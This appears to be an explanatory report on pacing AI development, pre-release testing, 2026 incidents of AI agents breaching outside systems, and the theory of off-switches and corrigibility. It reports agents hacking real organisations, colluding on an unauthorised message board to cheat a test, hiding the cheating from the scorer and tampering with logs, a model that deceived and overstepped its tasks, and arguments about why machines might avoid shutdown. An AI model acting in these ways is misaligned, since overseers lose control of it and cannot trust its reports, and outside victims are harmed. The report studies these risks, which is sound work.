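Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy guarantees society a better result than a speed limit when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly how much risk it likes. They also prove that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, a speed limit is the only policy with this best guarantee that the regulator would always be willing to stick to later.

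An earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), shows that a simple tax on development, though it might seem more flexible, can have arbitrarily bad results for society if there is no hard limit. Suppose the possible harm is rare but extreme, such as a pandemic. Each month without one makes the firm slightly more confident, which may be just enough for it to keep developing, even though a regulator with the same information would want it to stop. A long period without harm is evidence of safety, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, but a firm that bears little of the damage will act on that evidence much too soon.

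Koh and Sanguanmoo's theory gives regulators a type of rule, but they leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. They also think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, since people have learned a great deal from continued scaling and it has not yet caused significant harm. Because they assume that nobody can scale the technology back down, they don't say how much faster the limit could rise if the firm could reliably withdraw it.

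### Gan's pacing scenario

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan of Texas A&M University tries to quantify how fast a company should develop AI. The model company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable and doing safety research. The model covers the period from when AI can do all software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The catastrophe it considers is a permanent loss of human control over AI. An off-switch can't help after that, so all the protection has to come earlier.

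Gan separates the danger of running a model from the danger of building a stronger one. A company that slows down still has to take the same steps to reach the same capability, and it usually spends longer running each model. The extra time helps mainly if people use it for safety research that works. One slowdown that Gan considers sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety work. If safety research achieved nothing, this slowdown would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

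In the scenario, a regulator wants to keep the whole industry's risk of catastrophe below about 5% a month and to delay no advance by more than a year, because a longer delay could let a rival catch up. In Gan's solution, the company uses all its computing power for safety research for the first 12 months, then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

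The 8% figure applies if safety research is 69% as productive as in Gan's central case. If it is as productive as in the central case, the remaining risk is 2%. If it is less than 57% as productive, no policy can keep both promises. Between 57% and 69%, Gan can't say whether any policy would work.

Customers would get no service from the company for 30 months, and few companies would survive that. Gan values the lost service at only 13% of the five-year total, because later services are so much better and more plentiful. A plan with 7.5 months of pure safety research, followed by some service to customers, loses 4.1% of the five-year value and leaves a risk of about 8%. But it fulfills both promises only if safety research is at least as productive as in the central case.

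All these figures depend on judgments by the AI Futures Project, the group that wants to slow American AI first, and nobody has measured any of them. The group supplied the 75% risk, the 18 months and the estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. It also judged that strict regulation would cut the risk to about 40%. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause and works backwards to calculate that each month of safety research at the company's usual level removes 8.3% of all later risk. The fall from 75% to 8% can't be evidence that pausing works, because the calculation starts from a judgment that it does.

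Other people would start from very different estimates of the risk. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5–10%. A lower starting risk would make the year of lost service harder to justify. But if the regulator tightened the monthly limit in proportion, safety research would still have to be just as productive.

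The scenario is more useful for testing whether a policy is consistent. A regulator can't promise both low risk and a short delay without some evidence that safety research can deliver the necessary protection in time. A monthly limit also lets risk accumulate, and a constant risk at Gan's limit would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe over 30 months. His policy does much better only because the risk stays well below the limit for most of that time.

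Gan's central case favours a pause at the start, whereas Bostrom would build the system quickly and pause just before full deployment. They differ because they make different assumptions about learning. In a comparison using a milder 12-month pause, Gan finds that pausing at once cuts the risk by about 60 percentage points, and that no later start does better. But if safety research triples in productivity as AI improves, and half of what people learn from the first models no longer applies to the last ones, the best time to start the pause is about nine months in. Even then, the later pause cuts the risk by only 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate one, and a company that waits has to get through those nine months without a catastrophe.

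## Whether harms can be found before wide use, and how soon they are noticed

Gans's advice depends on whether people learn about AI's harms mainly from tests or from use. Events in 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence. Researchers tested one feared harm in a laboratory, and OpenAI cancelled a release because of what its own testers found. But AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems, and in some cases the agents' makers did not notice for months.

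### A laboratory trial with novices

Several developers could not rule out that their models would help a novice develop weapons. Most public studies of this danger had used written questions and plans, on which the best models already beat experts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had novices work in a real laboratory to see how far they got.

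The participants were 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

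The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), so AI gave no visible advantage. It did seem to help with parts of the work. About 69% of the AI group grew cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did it about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people or helped them considerably.

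Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

A regulator who had looked only at the written tests would have overestimated what a novice could do with these models. Learning this in the lab, without releasing anything, is a real success. But the trial was too small to be reassuring. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but hardly anyone did, which left little to compare. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

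The tasks were also easier in some ways than a real project, because the laboratory was already equipped, the materials were in stock, and nobody had to join the steps together. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because people will get better at using AI and the models will improve.

The models had improved before anyone could read the paper. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months later. Two new models came out during the trial, and the researchers added them in its last few weeks, the second four days before the end. If the firm's cautious director insisted on a trial like this before every release, she would wait most of a year for an answer that might be "probably not much, but we can't be sure". By then her engineers would have the next model ready, and the answer might not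 apply to it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Testers can study a model's behaviour on a computer much faster than novices can learn to grow cells. In September 2026, such tests led OpenAI to cancel the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its already released Astra model. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

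Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had improved in another respect, becoming less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's name for stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was hard to train an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. If a supplier's bank details are missing, for example, a lazy version of the firm's invoice agent gives up and an employee has to find them, while one trained never to give up might search a colleague's mailbox. A customer would notice the laziness on the first day but might not find out about the mailbox search for months.

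Testers can find a serious fault before a model is released, and a company will sometimes act on what they find. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over safety failures despite commercial reasons to release it. Anthropic launched its Sonnet 5.5 model on the day the cancellation became public, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* points out, and OpenAI's developer conference was about to begin.

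OpenAI had found the fault but not its cause. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it planned to look for the cause, keep the same base model for later versions and train it further with rewards for correct behaviour. If a later version passes the tests, the training may have removed the deception or produced a model that deceives only when it isn't being tested. The second possibility is plausible because the first Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested.

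OpenAI had released that first Astra even though outside testers couldn't say whether it was safe. It held back GPT-6.1 because its own testers had found something wrong. The two decisions suggest that OpenAI will release a model without evidence that it is safe, unless there is evidence of a fault. This is closer to Thierer's burden of proof than to Amodei's.

### Harms that testers can't reach

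Some harms depend on what millions of people do with a model over months or years. A tester can check whether a chatbot flatters people, but not how a lonely teenager will be doing after a year of talking to it every night. A teacher may not learn what pupils who relied on a chatbot have missed until they have to write an essay without it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite AI companions, whose popularity surprised most observers. Nobody could have measured people's attachment to these products when hardly anyone had used them.

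Effects on jobs are probably the hardest to find in advance, and they may stay unclear even after AI is widely used. Suppose employment starts to fall among workers under 25 in occupations where AI can do much of the work, while their older colleagues keep their jobs. AI is an obvious possible cause, since it can draft the routine documents that firms used to give to beginners. But firms also stop hiring beginners when borrowing is expensive, and an industry that hired too many people in a boom will hire fewer afterwards. An economist could compare firms that use AI heavily with firms that don't, but the heavy users may differ in other ways. For example, they may already have been trying to cut costs.

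Settling such a question could take years of payroll records, and by then the beginners would have missed their first jobs. Unlike in Gans's model, using AI may do a lot of damage to jobs before its effects are clear, and withdrawing the AI system would not restore the years of work people had lost.

This doesn't mean that the firm should wait, because waiting wouldn't show how its model affects employment. A gradual release would help more. If the firm offered the agent in some regions a year before others, economists could compare them, which they couldn't do if it released the agent worldwide at once. Harms like these also build up slowly, so people have some time to respond once they suspect a problem.

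### The delays of 2026

Break-ins are easier to study than effects on jobs, because each has a date when it happened and a date when someone discovered it. The dates below for the attack on Hugging Face and for Anthropic's three incidents come mainly from the companies. Those for Australia's Medicare statistics portal come mainly from documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out day by day.

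| | Attack on Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| When it happened | 11–13 July | 19 June (18 June in the US) | From April |
| When the developer found out | 20 July | By 12 August | 24 July |
| When the victim found out | By 13 July, by itself | E-mail sent 10 September, read 11 September | Developer sent notices on 27 July |
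| When the public found out | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September | 30 July |
| From event to developer's discovery | 9 days | Up to 54 days | About three months for the earliest |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, caught and contained the attack, reported it to the police and published a warning on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to one it used only for internal research.

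The shortest delay in the table is nine days, but it is longer if counted from the first sign of trouble. OpenAI's August technical report describes agents using shared software in May to communicate with one another in unexpected ways. In early July, agents compromised the same software and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as an admission that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

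OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at the company. Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had been using an unauthorised message board. Within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days working out how to get the cheating past the program that scored them. They also tried to tamper with the logs, which people need to reconstruct what an agent has done. If they had succeeded, the investigation would have been much harder.

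### A question about skin medicines

In the Medicare case, OpenAI was training an experimental model to answer research questions from published statistics. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the model turned to the Medicare portal and gained access to files that were not meant for the public. This was a routine research question rather than a hacking test, and someone listing dangerous requests to try on a model would be unlikely to include it.

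OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told Australia 29 days later, by e-mailing an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for tips from the public. Nobody read the message for almost 36 hours, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. Of the 97 days between the breach and the public announcement, finding the breach took up to 54, reporting it took at least 29, and the government's response took 14.

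Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach and promised to find out why the government's systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The delay mattered because the portal still had the weakness, which OpenAI knew about for a month before the government did. Services Australia confirmed it only on 15 September.

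OpenAI's description of the damage also changed. In its September e-mail, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays a fuller statement from the end of the month, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI still said that nobody's medical records had been accessed. A company may need weeks to establish what happened after it notices an incident. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the breaches, which affected websites of four Australian agencies, and for its response.

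### Anthropic's search

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next. The models were supposed to break into imaginary companies and were told they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, and they broke into three real organisations.

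In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious program in a public software library. The program stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real computer systems. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six that had affected real systems. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Spot checks are therefore a poor way to find such rare failures, and a developer has to search all its records for a particular sign of trouble. But the developer has to think of that sign first, which Anthropic did only after reading about OpenAI.

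OpenAI's review, which found the Medicare breach, also began because of Hugging Face. The discoveries in all three columns of the table therefore resulted from one victim that happened to notice an intruder. If Hugging Face's staff had been less alert, the developers might have taken far longer to find the other cases.

The table probably understates the usual delay as well, because it includes only incidents that someone has found, and undiscovered ones have the longest delays. OpenAI has warned that it could uncover more. According to Engadget, OpenAI has already disclosed that its agents targeted websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It also found more than 50 cases in which agents had taken pictures supplied by ChatGPT users and posted them on photo-sharing sites.

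### What a switch could have done

Even a perfect off-switch would have been useless in the Medicare case. An OpenAI employee would have had no reason to press it in June, and the agent had finished its work almost eight weeks before the company recorded the breach. In the example with Gans's model, the cautious director needed at least an 80% chance that the firm would notice a harm and that its switch would then work. In 2026 the developers repeatedly failed to notice harms. Only the attack on Hugging Face seems to have met resistance while it was going on. Hugging Face itself contained the attack, a week before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible.

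All these incidents happened during training or testing, so testing the model for longer instead of releasing it on Monday carries risks too, though the cautious director has been treating it as the harmless choice. Testers often switch safeguards off to find out what the underlying model can do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did, which would mean that customers were using a safer system than the testers were. Six more weeks of testing will protect people only if the firm can keep the agent contained and watches it closely.

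The more hopeful director can't claim these incidents as a success for early release either. In 2026 people learned a great deal about what AI agents do when left to work for days, without giving the agents to any customers. Running very large numbers of agents on long tasks exposed the behaviour. A company can do that in its own laboratory, without harming anyone if its containment is good.

### A warning or a repair job

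Optimists can point out how little damage the agents did. No patient records were taken in Australia, as far as OpenAI can tell. The software library's own security system removed the malicious program within about an hour. Anthropic's models got in through basic, well-known weaknesses, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that society should repair its ordinary defences. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report on the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it had been rather cautiously mapping out what it could do.

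Anthropic also found that its newest model behaved best. The oldest, Opus 4.7, kept attacking after writing in its reasoning that the target was real. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning, then dismissed it. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it had evidence that the target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic thinks the incidents had more to do with badly run tests than with badly behaved models. It draws "cautious optimism" from them but admits that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. OpenAI's next model got worse at staying within its limits, so newer models don't reliably behave better.

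Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, is much more alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face. In a post for Planned Obsolescence, she calls it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". The agents did little damage partly because of their goals. An agent seeking a statistic or a high test score has no reason to delete a hospital's files. An agent with the same skills and a destructive task could do far more harm in the nine days OpenAI needed to trace the attack, let alone in the weeks it needed to find the Medicare breach.

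The optimists are right that the damage came nowhere near extinction, but their policy is to find faults quickly and fix them, and the 2026 record on that is poor. OpenAI had a sign of trouble in May and still had a much larger problem in July. Agents broke into a government portal while looking up the price of skin cream, and nobody on either side noticed for weeks. People can't yet count on discovering harms as they happen.

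### What the companies did with their pauses

The incidents and the models' growing abilities led to several pauses, which the companies used mainly to improve security. None was a general halt to AI development.

On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the first Astra model had critical hacking abilities. It paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and expanded its testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it announced a pause in some of its model work. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic had also temporarily halted some training and tightened its security after its own incidents, according to an AI-generated summary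 in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI restarted its large paused training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but kept holding back some smaller experiments. Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, this one had a condition for ending, but OpenAI both set the condition and decided when it was met.

The new requirements didn't prevent the next failure. In September an agent in training got past OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. This time OpenAI noticed while the training run was still under way, and stopped it. It also paused training, testing and other use of its most capable models wherever they could use outside tools. Training of its most advanced models was still on hold on 29 September.

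It used part of this pause to improve its monitoring, and later built a system for stopping agents. Asianet Newsable reports that the new software is meant to flag odd behaviour within 15 minutes, which would be much faster than 54 days if it works as intended. Fifteen minutes might still be too slow for some harms. Anthropic's malicious program reached 15 computer systems in about an hour, and some of them may have run it in the first few minutes.

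Better monitoring doesn't explain why the models behave as they do. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs taught the agents to misbehave and whether a developer's remedy deals with the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI restarted its large run ten days after announcing the August pause, which was enough time to tighten security but probably not to answer METR's questions. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model in November might be long enough for one such investigation, if Anthropic uses the time for that.

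## Whether an AI system would accept being switched off

The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with their logs, and an agent that does this might also interfere with its off-switch. The earlier calculation of the reliability required treated the switch as equipment that sometimes fails. But a system that acts to avoid a shutdown could make the switch fail just when the firm needs it.

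### Why a machine might avoid its off-switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea of a switch back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in a 1951 radio talk imagined keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that a machine might act too fast for anyone to step in, so its makers had better be certain that they had given it the purpose they really wanted.

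In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a reason why a machine might also keep people away from the switch. It needs no fear of death for this. A machine that is off can't achieve its objective, whatever the objective is, so staying on is a useful step towards almost anything. As Stuart Russell of Berkeley puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. (Words like "prefer" are shorthand here. They mean that a system picks the actions that score best by its objective, and they imply nothing about feelings.)

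In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) say that a corrigible system should let people correct it or shut it down. It also shouldn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, and it should tend to repair broken safety measures and keep itself correctable as it changes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee crafty enough to block every attempt to fire him, perhaps by using legal technicalities or manipulating his colleagues.

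Omohundro's argument doesn't show that every capable system will resist being switched off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a machine may have several goals, and that some, such as respecting what people want, give it reasons not to avoid shutdown. He adds that a catastrophe for humanity would thwart many goals. A machine that cared about human welfare and saw that it was about to cause a disaster would have a reason to stop. This is a fair reply to the claim that resistance is inevitable, but it is less useful to the firm, which can't look inside its model to check which goals it has.

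Alexander Turner and colleagues gave Omohundro's argument a mathematical form, in which avoiding shutdown is the best course under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that counting possible goals is little help in predicting how any particular agent will behave. Developers shape a model's goals without choosing them precisely, so neither the count nor the developers' intentions can predict what a given model will do.

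### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues asked whether a machine could have its own reason not to interfere with its off switch. In their game, the machine moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. The machine aims only to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

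Suppose the firm's invoice agent receives an unusual bill from a builder. It estimates a 60% chance that the firm owes the money, in which case paying is worth +10, and a 40% chance that the bill is a mistake, in which case paying is worth −10. An employee knows whether the firm owes the money.

| The agent's choice | Bill is genuine (60%) | Bill is a mistake (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
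| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask an employee who is always right | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Ask an employee who is wrong one time in ten | +9 | −1 | 5 |

Asking a reliable employee first is worth 4 more on average than paying at once, because she prevents an average loss of 4. Even without a rule requiring it to obey her, the agent does better by its own objective if she can switch it off, because she will do so only when paying would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action would turn out good or bad.

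But the employee may err. If she does so with probability *e*, asking her is worth 6 − 10*e*. This is more than the 2 that paying at once is worth only if *e* is below 0.4. If she pressed the button at random, her choice would give the agent no information. Asking her would then be worth 1, and the agent would do better to pay at once.

The 0.4 is also the agent's chance of being wrong about the bill. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the agent should ask only if the employee is less likely to be wrong than it is. An agent that is 99% sure would ask only someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time. A completely certain agent expects no gain from asking even a perfect employee, and a loss from asking one who sometimes makes mistakes. So a machine has less incentive to defer as it becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

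Sometimes a machine should ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red button. If the machine's beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve, its gain from waiting comes to

σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*

where μ is the machine's best estimate of the value and σ² measures how unsure it is. The human is more likely to approve good actions than bad ones, and *s* is how steeply her approval rises with their value, on average. The last term, *c*, is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. In the toddler's car, μ is far from zero, while σ² and *s* are tiny, so the total is negative. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, extend the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. They find that the machine's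 choice always depends on just five statistics.

Making the machine less confident than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait, but also makes it less useful, because it gets worse at picking an action to propose. The loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, which is very large for an agent that runs a company's accounts.

The agent also loses nothing by asking. If waiting for the employee cost the business more than 4 in late fees, the agent would do better to pay without asking her. The employee is, in the game, the agent's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that if there were other sources, an agent might disable its switch, learn what she wants from them, and then decide.

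### When the objective contains a mistake

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises a more basic problem. The machine in the off-switch game defers because someone has correctly programmed it to pursue what the human wants, with the right uncertainty about what that is. People want an off-switch partly in case that programming is wrong.

In his example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows how the gamble will turn out, and a properly built machine follows her advice. But in one machine out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the machine calculates that the gamble is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it gambles whatever she advises. The true result is −50 in half of those cases, or 5% of all cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since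 she can never gain more than 2, her expected result is negative whatever advice she gives.

Adding an off-switch that the machine may obey or ignore doesn't help, because the faulty machine treats her instruction as information about the gamble and still rates the gamble as good regardless of what she says. A hard-wired stop, which works whatever the machine calculates, helps because she can recommend the safe action and stop any machine that gambles anyway. This earns her 0.9 on average. But if the faulty machine can find a path that avoids the point where the stop works, it takes that path and her average turns negative again.

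Carey concludes that obedience should depend on as few things as possible, ideally one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on a correct model of everything people value. This seems right to methodical engineers in any field, and it applies even better to the way companies now build models than to the programs Carey had in mind, because engineers don't type in a modern model's objective and so can't proofread it for a wrong sign.

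### When the machine knows more

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that even a machine with the right objective, working for a person who never makes a mistake, should sometimes act without giving her the chance to switch it off.

Their example is about deleting files. A woman's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has obtained some code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

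| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, her best plan is to refuse on version 1.0, where new code would crash the computer, and approve on version 2.0. They then score 1 on average. They average 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. Old code does little damage on the wrong version, and asking before running it on version 1.0 would lose the +3, because she would refuse to avoid a crash that old code can't cause.

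The assistant could solve this particular problem by telling her which code it has. Garber and colleagues show that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. This is harder when there is more to explain than the human has time to hear, as there would be with an agent that has read every e-mail in a business. But in some versions of the game, the machine waits less often when the human is better informed, or when the two can exchange a few short messages.

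Another of their results is that a machine that already knows everything the human knows does best by never waiting. Taken literally, this means that no sufficiently well-informed AI system should have an off-switch. But the result holds only because the game assumes that the machine and the human share an objective, and an off-switch is mostly useful in case they don't.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the machine a small set of separate, strictly ranked objectives, rather than making obedience depend on uncertainty about what people want. A lower objective counts only when the higher ones are tied. Safety objectives such as deferring to people and keeping the switch usable rank above the task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disabling the switch. He proves that this works in a version of the game in which the machine has private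 information. Engineers would still have to train the ranking into a model without error, and Carey's objection applies to that step too.

### Compensating a machine for being switched off

An older proposal is to make the AI system indifferent to being shut down. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first hint of betrayal. A very intelligent system could defeat this safeguard just by taking control of the detonator or the guard. Armstrong suggests designing the system to be indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to try.

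One way to do this is to compensate the agent for being switched off. If the invoice agent's expected score for carrying on is 8, its designers also give it 8 if somebody switches it off. It then gains nothing by preventing or causing the shutdown.

The balance has to be exact. If the machine scores 9 for a shutdown, its best option is to stop work and switch itself off. If it scores 7, it has a reason to resist. Even at exactly 8, as Carey shows, the outcome may depend on small side effects. The machine lets people stop it if avoiding the switch would slightly lower its score, but avoids the switch if doing so would slightly raise its score, perhaps because the switch contains computing hardware it could use for something else. An indifferent machine also has no reason to repair a broken switch, or to make sure that any helper programs it creates will obey one. According to Hadfield-Menell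 and colleagues, the best result Soares and colleagues could achieve was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes using the overpayment problem deliberately, by building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. These systems would do useful work because their owners offered shutdown in return. If such a system became able to escape its controls, it would use that ability to switch itself off, which would warn its makers. Soares and colleagues had worried that a system like this would manipulate or frighten people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson think they can overcome this problem, but a system that can get what it wants by alarming people is an odd choice for routine office work.

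### Systems that learn from interruptions

A machine can also learn to avoid its off-switch without anyone intending it to. A warehouse robot, for example, might earn a small reward for sorting boxes indoors and a bigger one for fetching boxes from the yard. When it rains, a worker stops the robot and carries it inside, so half of its trips to the yard earn nothing. The robot learns to expect less reward from the yard and stays indoors even on dry days. It might equally learn to avoid the worker.

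Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, look for training methods that don't have this effect. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) summarises the aim: agents should learn how the world works without learning the pattern of interruptions. Some existing methods achieve this. Q-learning judges each step by the best action the robot could take next, so it doesn't matter if a worker stepped in. Sarsa, a similar method, judges each step by what actually happened next, so interruptions affect what it learns, but Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change fixes this.

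Safe interruption stops a system from developing a habit of avoiding the off-switch while it learns, but it doesn't protect against a finished system that can work out, from general knowledge of the world, that a shutdown would interfere with its task.

### Thornley's theorems and his proposal

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked why all these approaches had problems. He wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. He proved three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they have to give something up to do so.

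In Thorstad's account of the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Suppose the chance of a press is 30% if the agent does nothing, 10% if it interferes to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to press the button itself. Suppose it expects to achieve a value of 8 if it carries on and 3 if it stops. Doing nothing is then worth 6.5, interfering 7.5 and trying to press the button 3.5, so the agent interferes. If the values of carrying on and stopping were swapped, it would try to press the button. It has no reason to do either only if it values the two outcomes equally.

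Thornley needs six assumptions for this. Most are standard in decision theory, such as the assumption that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The sixth is that the agent cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. Thorstad thinks some of the natural ways to avoid Thornley's conclusion deny this sixth assumption, since a developer might train a model to treat avoiding tampering as a goal in itself.

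He also compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found on a walk but drops it when told. A machine might likewise prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The comparison is helpful but covers only half the problem. Plenty of dogs that drop things on command have also learned to eat them out of sight, and Thornley's second requirement addresses this kind of evasion.

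Thornley proposes giving the agent *incomplete preferences*. It would have ordinary preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, so it would still try to do good work while it was on. But it would have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one.

Having no preference differs from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two identical £10 notes will take whichever one comes with an extra penny, but someone who can't decide between a career in law and one in music still can't decide if the law firm adds £100 to the salary. An agent that lacks a preference in this second sense won't be swayed by the trifles Carey describes, such as a small bonus for avoiding shutdown, so designers don't have to calculate the compensation exactly.

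Thornley and several colleagues have trained simple agents along these lines in small simulated worlds. The agents learned to pursue goals effectively within a run of any given length and to choose between lengths more or less at random. Those worlds are very far from the work of handling a company's accounts. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the idea with the off-switch game's uncertainty about what people want. Thorstad argues that the technical solutions so far impose a high "safety tax", meaning that the agents perform worse at their jobs. For instance, an agent with no preference for a longer run might do little to avoid breaking down. The firm would have to decide whether an invoice agent that people can reliably stop is worth having if it does the job somewhat worse.

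### Tests of current models

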